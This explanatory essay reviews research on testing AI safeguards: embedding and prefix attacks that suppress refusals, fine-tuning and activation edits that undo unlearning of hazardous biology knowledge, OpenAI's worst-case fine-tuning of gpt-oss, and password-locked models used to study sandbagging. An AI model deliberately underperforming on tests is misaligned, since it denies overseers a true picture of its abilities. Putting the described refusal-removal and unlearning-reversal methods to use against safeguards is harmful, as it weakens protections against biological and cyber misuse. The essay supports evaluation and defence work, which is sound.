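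In *Soft Prompt Threats*, an early study of embedding attacks on open models, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised universal perturbations on 130 harmful requests, a quarter of the set, and tested them on the rest. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen requests, compared with 88.8% for a short fine-tuning run. The attack needed no examples of harmful answers, so it seems to have suppressed refusals in general rather than supplied particular answers.

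Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it 55 questions and counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of the attack's attempts. The model got 2 right without an attack, and the original Llama 2 got 19. Attacks optimised separately for each question raised the model's score to at most 14, while universal attacks raised it to as much as 17. Schwinn and colleagues think the separate attacks overfitted to producing the chosen opening, which made them worse at drawing out what came after it. The difference is only three questions, but it suggests that a universal attack can be the stronger test as well as the more trustworthy one.

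Testers can also limit the perturbation. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on its size, and Fort left size limits for future work. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses a related precaution, letting attackers change only a small share of each embedding. If Fort's rule holds for such small shares, allowing changes to one number in 32 would cut the amount of text an attacker could force by a factor of 32. But a small change isn't necessarily a natural one. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had worked through those pathways. They then tested whether distance from the nearest natural activation could identify those interventions. On a score where 0.5 means guessing, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on the grammar task. On pronouns, the interventions that worked through the hidden pathways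 tended to stay closer to natural activations than the others did.

Even a universal attack with a size limit supplies the opening of the answer, so testers should judge only what the attacker didn't provide. In the Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues used openings that left out the answer, then checked whether the model supplied it. For harmful requests, however, they searched the answers for refusal phrases and scored how toxic the language was, but didn't check whether the information was correct. Mishra and colleagues also relied on refusal phrases, and by that measure 48% of Gemma's answers were successes before any attack. An answer that begins "Sure, here is a guide" and continues with false information would pass such a test even though a criminal couldn't use it.

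## Does an attack on an unlearned model recover knowledge or put it there?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A developer collects a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well, such as general biology. The developer then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on questions about the forget set but still does well on questions about the retain set. Ideally, nobody could tell the result apart from a model that had never trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce such a model, but it usually costs too much.

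A low score on the forbidden subject may mean only that unlearning suppressed the knowledge, as refusal training does, rather than removed it. Removing it would be a much stronger safeguard, because even a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Researchers therefore attack unlearned models through their weights and activations as well as through prompts. If the score goes back up, they usually conclude that the knowledge was there all along.

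An attack that gets knowledge out of an unlearned model shows that the model still had it only if the attack didn't supply it. Information injection happens when an attack adds the knowledge it then appears to recover. Forcing a model to recite a chosen text is an extreme case. Injection is harder to spot when a tester trains a model on biology papers and then asks it about biology.

It also matters whether the tester wants to know if the knowledge is still in the weights or if a real attacker could get it from the model more easily than from elsewhere. Suppose it takes 500 virology papers to restore a model's knowledge. The knowledge may well have been in the weights, but someone who already has the papers might gain little from the model. A model with no trace of the knowledge could be more worrying if a day's training on public text made it a competent tutor.

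### Five samples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. One version was trained with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on the forbidden subject. Another was trained with NPO, which makes the answers in the forget set less likely. The third, included for comparison, had ordinary refusal training on the same subject. Before the attacks, all three scored below 30% on the test, and guessing would score 25%.

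| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
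| Adding an optimised prefix of about 100 tokens | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The five samples came from the forbidden subject, but they were only paper abstracts and can't have taught the RMU model much of what it gained. Its score rose by 32.5 percentage points, or about 414 of the 1,273 questions. The ten samples from the retain set, which by definition leaves out the forbidden material, had almost the same effect.

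Two of the other attacks, deleting weights and removing directions, involved no training. Deleting weights is unlikely to add facts. Łucki and colleagues first found the directions to remove by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which could still answer the questions. When they used only the unlearned model to find the directions, removing them still raised the RMU model's score to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

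Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), repeats this conclusion and describes a possible mechanism. NPO seems to leave the weights at a point where the training objective is satisfied but small changes in many directions undo the unlearning. That would help explain why text with no answers in it can reverse unlearning. NPO still held up best in the table, though it damaged the model's general knowledge more than RMU did.

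### How much can a prompt carry?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that attacks like these may have taught the models what they seemed to recover. (They describe the five samples as coming from the retain set, which would make that result more striking than it was.) Their most surprising argument concerns the optimised prefix. Choosing one answer from four takes two bits of information, and each token from Zephyr's vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry about 15 bits. So they compare

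answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

prefix: 100 tokens × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The 0.55 is roughly the share of questions the model got right with the prefix. In principle, then, the prefix could have held the answers to more than half the test.

The first figure is, if anything, too high. A model would also score about 55% if the prefix gave it the answers to 520 questions and it guessed on the other 780. That prefix would need only 1,040 bits.

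But a prefix can supply answers only if the program that optimised it had access to them. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The program also favoured prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original Zephyr, which still had the knowledge, but it compared the two models only on those six questions and the first few dozen tokens of the replies. The original model's activations on a question about one virus should contain very little information about the answer to a question about another. They contain much more about how an undamaged model processes biology, and a prefix that restores this processing doesn't give the model any answers.

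Choosing the best-scoring prefix could also have raised the score a little. If researchers try a thousand useless prefixes and report the one with the best test score, luck alone will raise the score by about four percentage points. The prefix raised the RMU model's score by 24 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues support their argument with a control experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted to the questions. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this model, and gave the prefix to a copy they had not trained on the test. That copy's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

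Unlearning can't explain this rise, because the ordinary copy had never been through it. But the program that wrote the prefix had access to a model with the whole test in its weights, so the prefix may have carried answers from that model. The original Zephyr came out before the test did, so it couldn't have supplied memorised answers in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues. The prefix may also have helped the small model use knowledge already in its weights, or pointed it to a shortcut. A rule such as always choosing the longest answer can be encoded in very few bits and requires no knowledge of biology. Separating these explanations would require a second prefix, optimised in the same way on a model that hadn't memorised the test.

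The control experiment therefore shows that a prefix can raise scores without undoing any unlearning, but neither it nor the bit count shows that the prefix for the RMU model contained answers.

Another result from Feng and colleagues is stronger evidence against the prefix attack. With the prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when graded on the answer letter it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer in its own words. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues' prefixes could get the model to discuss the subject again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. A criminal needs the answer itself, so the higher score is weak evidence of what a customer could extract.

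If an attack teaches a model some of the answers, the model's score will be too high. A company that treats the score as an upper bound will then be too cautious, but a company that uses scores to choose between two unlearning methods could pick the wrong one, because the attack may teach one model more than the other.

### Learning about people who don't exist

Fine-tuning can also add information to a model, even when the training data seems unrelated to the test. Feng and colleagues showed this with TOFU, a standard unlearning dataset about 200 fictitious authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the dataset, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

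After fine-tuning on facts about some invented authors, Phi-1.5 scored significantly higher on questions about others. It had no knowledge of these other authors to recover, and facts about one invented person can't reveal facts about another. The model may have learned patterns that the right answers shared, or got better at multiple-choice questions. A tester who ran the same fine-tuning on an unlearned model would have seen a similar rise and might have called it recovery.

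The way to tell is to run the same attack on a model that never trained on the forbidden material. Let U, O and N be the scores of the unlearned model, the original model and the never-trained model, all measured after the attack. A reasonable estimate of how much knowledge remained is

(U − N) / (O − N)

which is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than one that never had the knowledge, and 1 if it does as well as the original.

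Suppose a tester gets these scores on a test with 1,000 questions:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 68% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 50% |
| Never-trained, if the attack teaches little | 26% | 30% |
| Never-trained, if the attack teaches a lot | 26% | 48% |

Without the last two rows, the tester would conclude that the attack had recovered 23 of the 38 points lost to unlearning, and that the unlearning had largely failed. That is about right if the never-trained model reaches only 30%, because the formula then gives 20/38, or 53%. If the never-trained model reaches 48% and the unlearned model's scores stay the same, the formula gives 2/20, or 10%, and a two-point difference on a test of this size could easily be chance.

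Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, call comparison with a model retrained from scratch the gold standard. They add that it is usually impractical because retraining is expensive and researchers often don't have the original training data. The same baseline would have helped with the 65-model comparison, where the strongest attacks trained the models on biology papers. Most researchers have had to look for substitutes.

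### Train on some facts, test on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. After unlearning, the weights should have zero mutual information with the removed fact, which means that knowing the weights wouldn't help anyone guess it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that date and then truly unlearned it, the final weights should not be predictably different.

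To test whether an attack recovers knowledge or teaches it, researchers split the forbidden facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help with the other. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on the first, and test it on the second. Retraining on the first group might reverse a general tendency to hide such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in the second. The attacker can therefore train on hundreds of facts without giving away the test answers.

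Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. Their datasets were questions about the years of twentieth-century events, questions on school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. With every method, the retrained unlearned model scored more than 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, as long as the unlearning hadn't done much harm to the model's other abilities.

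The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 57%. That score would give it 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results were very different for facts that Llama 3 had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for random names, then ran the same experiment. With two of the three methods, the ratio was below 35%. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on the test group was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model never trained on the birthdays would have had a ratio of about 31%. So with those two methods, retraining probably recovered almost none of the birthdays.

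Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in its main training. With invented facts, a baseline model that was never trained on them is easy to find, because any model released before the facts existed qualifies. But if those facts are taught by fine-tuning, unlearning may look better than it would on real knowledge about pathogens, for which a baseline is expensive to build.

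A test like this also needs a positive control to show that it can find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger made one by training only the first half of a model's layers on a set of birthdays until the model scored 98%. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half must still have contained the birthdays. The model's score fell to 35%, and retraining it on other birthdays brought the score back to 83%. This high score after retraining is good evidence that knowledge remained. They acknowledge that the attack could still miss hidden facts that a model stores separately from one another, so a low score wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

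### Jogging the memory

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use the term "benign relearning" for attacks that restore forbidden knowledge by training on harmless text that doesn't contain it. In their clearest example, they trained a model on all the facts about the fictitious authors, unlearned some of those facts, and then retrained it on questions about one author's novel *Promise by the Seine*. When they asked for the author's other books, the model named *Le Petit Sultan*, which wasn't in the retraining text. Multiple-choice tricks can't explain this answer, and the model couldn't have guessed the title because the book is invented.

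The attack recovered missing names or titles more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when the unlearning had gone further. Retraining for too long also made the attack less effective.

Hu and colleagues used a toy experiment to investigate why the attack works. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When each original list had contained the pair seven times, the retrained model produced "Mark" every time. With three repetitions it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did. The last result is a rough control, suggesting that the retraining text alone didn't teach the model to say "Mark". Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between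 them intact.

Their experiment on dangerous biology is harder to interpret. They retrained unlearned models on general paragraphs that were based on public articles and didn't answer any of the test questions. A language model then graded the written answers from 1 to 10. In one case the original model averaged 5.92, the unlearned model 1, and the retrained model 5.08. But the grades partly reflected how relevant an answer was, so a model that went from gibberish to fluent writing about viruses could have gained several points without getting the facts right. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the biology would have shown how many points could be gained this way.

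Researchers also disagree about which harmless text works best. Hu, Kale and colleagues tested text at three levels of relevance, the lowest being placeholder Latin, and concluded that a related topic matters most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure matters more. In its experiments, models recovered forgotten answers after training on text that had the same format but described different people or things. If so, testers can't rule out injection by choosing training text on another topic, because text in the right format might also improve the score of a model that never had the knowledge.

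### How fast is suspiciously fast?

Another approach is to train the model on the forbidden material itself and measure how quickly it learns. Relearning a subject in 20 steps suggests that the model still had the knowledge, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is usually no baseline to compare this with. A capable model might learn a new subject that quickly, especially if the subject is small. Slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, because defences such as RepNoise can hinder fine-tuning without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger got past RepNoise by trying many more training settings.

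*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which also uses the fictitious authors, compares how quickly several unlearned versions of Llama 2 and a model retrained without the forgotten facts pick those facts up. The version unlearned with the paper's own method picked them up more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than the retrained model. Even the best of the unlearning methods therefore seems to have left some trace of the knowledge.

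*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and corrects a different mistake. Researchers often report how much an attack raises a score, but that depends on where the score started. An attack that raises one model's score from 25% to 50% and another's from 40% to 55% has a larger effect on the first, but the second ends with a higher score. The paper compares versions of two methods that had almost the same score before the attack, and the new method still had lower scores afterwards. This is better evidence of progress, though a lower score could also mean that the attack has become less effective rather than that less knowledge remains.

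### Models that never learned

The most direct alternative to unlearning is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, it first removed documents containing two or more of about 6,000 terms typical of papers on biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

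The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the forbidden subject. The attack went through the documents twice, in 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The longest run in the study by Łucki and colleagues took 3,000 steps, and the longest in the study by Deeb and Roger took 1,570. Filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

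Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles produced an even clearer difference. It quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The articles couldn't have taught either kind of model much about the subject, so the models with circuit breakers must have recovered knowledge they already had, which the filtered models apparently lacked.

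These filtered models are also the closest available baseline for a model never trained on the material in WMDP-Bio, and their scores suggest that such a model would do better than the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 40% to 41% on the full test, against 53% for the unfiltered model. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answer options. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered model 43%. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised both kinds of model by only about two points, so the filtered models' lower scores weren't just due to unfamiliarity with the format.

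An unlearned model that scores 30% therefore scores below a model never trained on the subject. Unlearning has probably damaged its general ability to answer biology questions, including its ability to recognize a plausible answer. An attack might repair that ability and raise the score by ten points or more without recovering dangerous knowledge or adding new knowledge.

The three models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. They were much larger than Zephyr and may have used some real biology to choose, so their scores may overstate what shortcuts alone can achieve. Even so, the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues got with the prefix no longer looks like strong evidence that dangerous knowledge remained, though their 62.4% from five samples still does.

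The filter in *Deep Ignorance* missed some documents, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the test, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, probably because complying takes little specialised knowledge.

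### When teaching counts

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on anything they can find. If training on published papers turns the model into a useful assistant for making a weapon, the danger is the same whether the training recovered knowledge already in the weights or added it, so a safety test for this threat should treat the two cases alike. The same applies to a closed model whose developer sells fine-tuning, unless the developer screens the training data effectively.

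| What the developer claims | What the attack may teach the model | What to compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge has gone from the weights | Nothing that helps with the tested facts | A never-trained model after the same attack |
| Customers can't extract it with prompts | Only what a customer could put in a prompt | What the customer could find without the model |
| People who download the model can't restore it | Anything they could realistically obtain | Reading the material, or training another open model on it |

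These claims call for opposite test designs. To find out whether knowledge remains, a tester should keep the training data small and unrelated to the test. But ten unrelated samples are far too few to assess the risk from people who download the model. Those attackers could use thousands of relevant samples, so containment fails, and a low score would be weak evidence about what they could achieve.

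It isn't obvious how much data to allow the attacker. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, so computing power is unlikely to stop them. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are deliberately harmless stand-ins. Collecting dangerous material could require expertise that most attackers don't have, and an attacker who did have it might not need the model.

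An attacker can also supply knowledge without any training, by putting it in the prompt. Filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no defence held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. However, anyone who can find the right abstract can also read it, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure how much the model adds.

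## Does fine-tuning for harm set a ceiling on what a model can do?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can train a private copy to be as dangerous as possible and test what it can do. If the copy still can't give much help with a biological weapon, people with less skill and money than the developer probably can't get that help from the released model either. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It suits open-weight models because it assumes that refusals and other safeguards will fail.

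However, the retrained copy's score is a ceiling only if nobody who downloads the model will train it better than the developer did, and the developer has to argue for that separately.

### Willing and able

Training for harm can stop a model from refusing, and it can make the model better at dangerous work. A developer who makes only the first change gets a helpful-only model, which tries to answer every request.

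Testers use helpful-only models to stand in for a perfect jailbreak, one that works on every request without making the answers worse. Real jailbreaks often fail, and when they work, the answers may be wrong. So if the helpful-only version can't do something, a customer who jailbreaks the ordinary version shouldn't be able to make it do that either.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model, in this way. They call it an "upper-bound proxy" for what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. For hacking tests they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, so a jailbreak would have had almost no refusals to remove.

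This bound doesn't cover people who can retrain the model, since they can make the second change too. It would also be too low if removing the refusals damaged the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues checked for this when they rewarded gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI was preparing to release, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on graduate-level science questions stayed about the same.

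Testing only the release version of a model can badly understate what the model can do. On a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the release version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while experts score about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model for harm, it scored higher than the experts.

### A seven-figure attacker

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a skilled and well-funded group could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could continue training an existing one.

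To simulate an attacker, they used OpenAI's system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions. The training data included public and in-house material, plus a synthetic set aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must get past a security measure to find a hidden string of text.

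They then compared the results with o3's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The safety argument is therefore that gpt-oss trained for harm is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other tests. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The training mattered, but most of the gain came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser.

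Neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next moves. None of these additions raised scores by more than four percentage points.

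A small gain could mean that the model was already near its limit or that the training was poor. Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. A lack of hacking knowledge is therefore an unlikely cause, but this doesn't show that the model was near its limit, because better software around it might fix these problems.

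### Stronger than real attackers, and weaker

OpenAI's test attacker had resources that almost no criminal has: a leading laboratory's training methods, o3 to help create training data, and biology datasets that OpenAI had built with specialists. Wallace and colleagues point out that even assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. So the test gives a fairly convincing upper bound on what a lone novice could get the model to do.

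It is less convincing for the attacker they describe, who has a million dollars or more and no deadline. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and left out important skills. The hacking set, for example, contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The model worked through a basic browser or terminal, although other researchers had got better results with software that tracks progress and lets one agent delegate to others. They also did no further pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows from text.

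Pretraining matters here because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text, and an attacker might put such material back. OpenAI had also roughly halved the data from several ordinary biology datasets. To see whether the halving made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, which they take as a sign that an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding biology text.

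That seems too optimistic, because the comparison only tested the effect of having half as much of some ordinary biology data. We can't infer much from it about what would happen if an attacker restored the hazardous documents that the filter had removed completely. Stricter filtering made a large and lasting difference in *Deep Ignorance*, which suggests that the missing documents can matter. But in the open DNA and protein sequence models described in Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge may survive filtering, and common techniques can recover it.

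OpenAI's test attacker also changed the weights only by further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods, such as merging two models and storing the weights less precisely, though it isn't obvious that any of them would make gpt-oss better at biology than OpenAI's training did.

Attackers can also build on one another's work, or on the work of people who mean no harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. A criminal could start from the improved version and spend far less than a million dollars. OpenAI's threat model leaves this case out, so containment fails for an attacker who waits for someone else to do the expensive retraining.

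### Compared with what?

The absolute risk of releasing a model is how much harm people could do with it, and the marginal risk is how much the release adds to the harm people could already do with other models. A model might have a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. They compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, though often by small margins. When gpt-oss had neither retraining nor a browser, at least one of the other models usually performed at or near its level.

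But Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rivals the intensive training for harm that gpt-oss received. Instead, they used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the rivals' refusals, and included a commercial product thought to be DeepSeek R1 with web search. They acknowledge that leaving out the training underestimates the rivals at their worst, and so tends to make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.

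The size of the error depends on two unknown quantities. Let g be the score OpenAI got from gpt-oss, and G the best score anyone could get from it. Let r be the score of an untrained rival, and R the best score anyone could get from that rival. The measured difference is g − r, while the true difference is G − R, so

(g − r) − (G − R) = (R − r) − (G − g)

The comparison overstates the marginal risk if training would raise the rival's score by more than a better attacker could add to OpenAI's result for gpt-oss. Suppose gpt-oss scores 62 after training and the rival scores 58 without it, so gpt-oss seems to be ahead by 4. If training would raise the rival to 65, and a better attacker could get 64 from gpt-oss, the rival is actually ahead by 1.

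The error is probably in this direction, because gpt-oss had been trained heavily for harm and the rivals hadn't been trained for it at all. An error in this direction means that the rivals were more dangerous than they appeared, which makes the release look safer by the marginal standard but doesn't lower G.

A series of releases can also be dangerous even if each adds very little risk. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some test, and a model scoring 70 would be a serious threat. If five developers in turn each release a model 4 points better than the last, the fifth reaches 70, though each developer could truthfully say that its model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the "net new harm"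 from the release is limited, which is a claim about marginal risk.

### How far below the line?

Even if gpt-oss added little to what was already available, it may not have been safely below High. The argument that it was relies on o3 being below that level, and METR describes o3 as close to it. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using when METR began its review. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. A model that roughly matches o3 is therefore also close to High, and a modest improvement in training or tools might be enough for it to reach that level.

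An inability argument can succeed even if the model passes some tests, as long as the model lacks one skill that the attacker needs and can't get elsewhere. The retrained gpt-oss was still worse than experts at debugging protocols after training designed to teach it that skill, which is stronger evidence of inability than a failure without that training would be. But an attacker with laboratory experience might not need the model's help with debugging.

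Tests like these can also overstate the danger. A novice who gets perfect written advice may still contaminate every sample, because much laboratory skill is manual. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material that resembled some of the tests, so its scores may have risen more than its usefulness to a criminal. Overstating the danger is acceptable in a cautious upper bound, but it makes the scores a poor predictor of actual harm.

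Wallace and colleagues say their study was meant to be only one input to the risk level, which OpenAI decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. This answers the criticism that they drew too strong a conclusion from a few tests, but it means that much of the safety argument is not in the published results.

METR examined part of that argument in a review published in October 2025. OpenAI had shown METR an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and results from applying the method to o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table lists eight as adopted. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the other.

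Some of the changes directly affected the ceiling. METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the synthetic set of flawed protocols. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent item, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how capable the retrained model was but can't check how far it fell below OpenAI's threshold for High.

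METR's approval also has limits. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days and didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the text before publication. METR says it made one material edit as a result, removing a reference to the confidential draft, and did not change its conclusions.

### Models with something to hide

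Nobody knows the true ceiling of gpt-oss, so researchers can't measure how much OpenAI's training missed. They can measure this on models where they have hidden an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability by fine-tuning without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues used the same kind of model in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

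The password gives researchers a known target. If a model solves 60% of problems with the password and 10% without it, a perfect elicitation method should raise its score without the password to about 60%. A method that reaches only 30% would set the ceiling too low for a model whose ability was unknown.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the exercise more adversarial. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. A second team had to work out which versions were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly using prompts and the models' activations, and two when it could also train the models.

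| What the tester had | How much hidden ability it brought out |
|---|---|
| A few good demonstrations of the task | Most or all of it on code and maths problems; Taylor and colleagues needed only one demonstration |
| A few hundred correct answers | Most of it on multiple-choice questions |
| Demonstrations from a mediocre model | Some of it, however many demonstrations there were |
| Rewards for success, but no demonstrations | Often most of it, but little if the model almost never succeeded to begin with |
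| Demonstrations of tasks on which the model wasn't underperforming | Little |
| Training not to refuse | Little |

The first row is encouraging because training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the hidden ability of every sandbagging model in the study by Taylor and colleagues. The second team still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging, partly because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. That improvement makes sandbaggers harder to catch, but it helps in finding a ceiling because it shows that an honest model's earlier score was too low.

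Greenblatt and colleagues also found that demonstrations from one area could unlock ability in another. When they hid a model's ability at both coding and maths, training on one of the two could restore both, sometimes even when each had its own password. The demonstrations in the fifth row of the table differ because they came from tasks on which the model was already performing as well as it could, so training on them did not push it to stop underperforming elsewhere. A tester who trains on a harmless neighbouring subject to avoid dangerous material could choose such tasks without realising it.

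The last row gives a reason for caution about helpful-only models: a model can comply with every request and still answer badly. Training that rewards compliance doesn't necessarily change this. A helpful-only version therefore represents a perfect jailbreak only if nothing but refusals keeps the user from getting the model's full ability. Developers would do better to add a few correct demonstrations of the test itself, as Taylor and colleagues recommend.

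Weak demonstrations and rare successes become bigger problems as models improve. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was more capable than the earlier model, this fine-tuning might have left some of its ability hidden. Demonstrations from human experts will have the same problem once a model knows more than the experts do.

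Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher, but it needs some successes to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues hid one model's skill at maths by training it to imitate a very weak model with only a billion weights. The trained model then found so few correct solutions that reinforcement learning worked much less well than it did on code. Something similar could happen with a long hacking operation that a model never completes. The model's score would stay near zero whether the ability was absent or just hard to bring out.

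Even perfect results on password-locked models would cover only part of what a real attacker can do. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover abilities that some prompt could already bring out, and they exclude gains from tools, from software built around the model, and from fine-tuning runs large enough to teach new skills. A password is also an unusually simple way to hide an ability. Small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to unlock than one following a simple rule.

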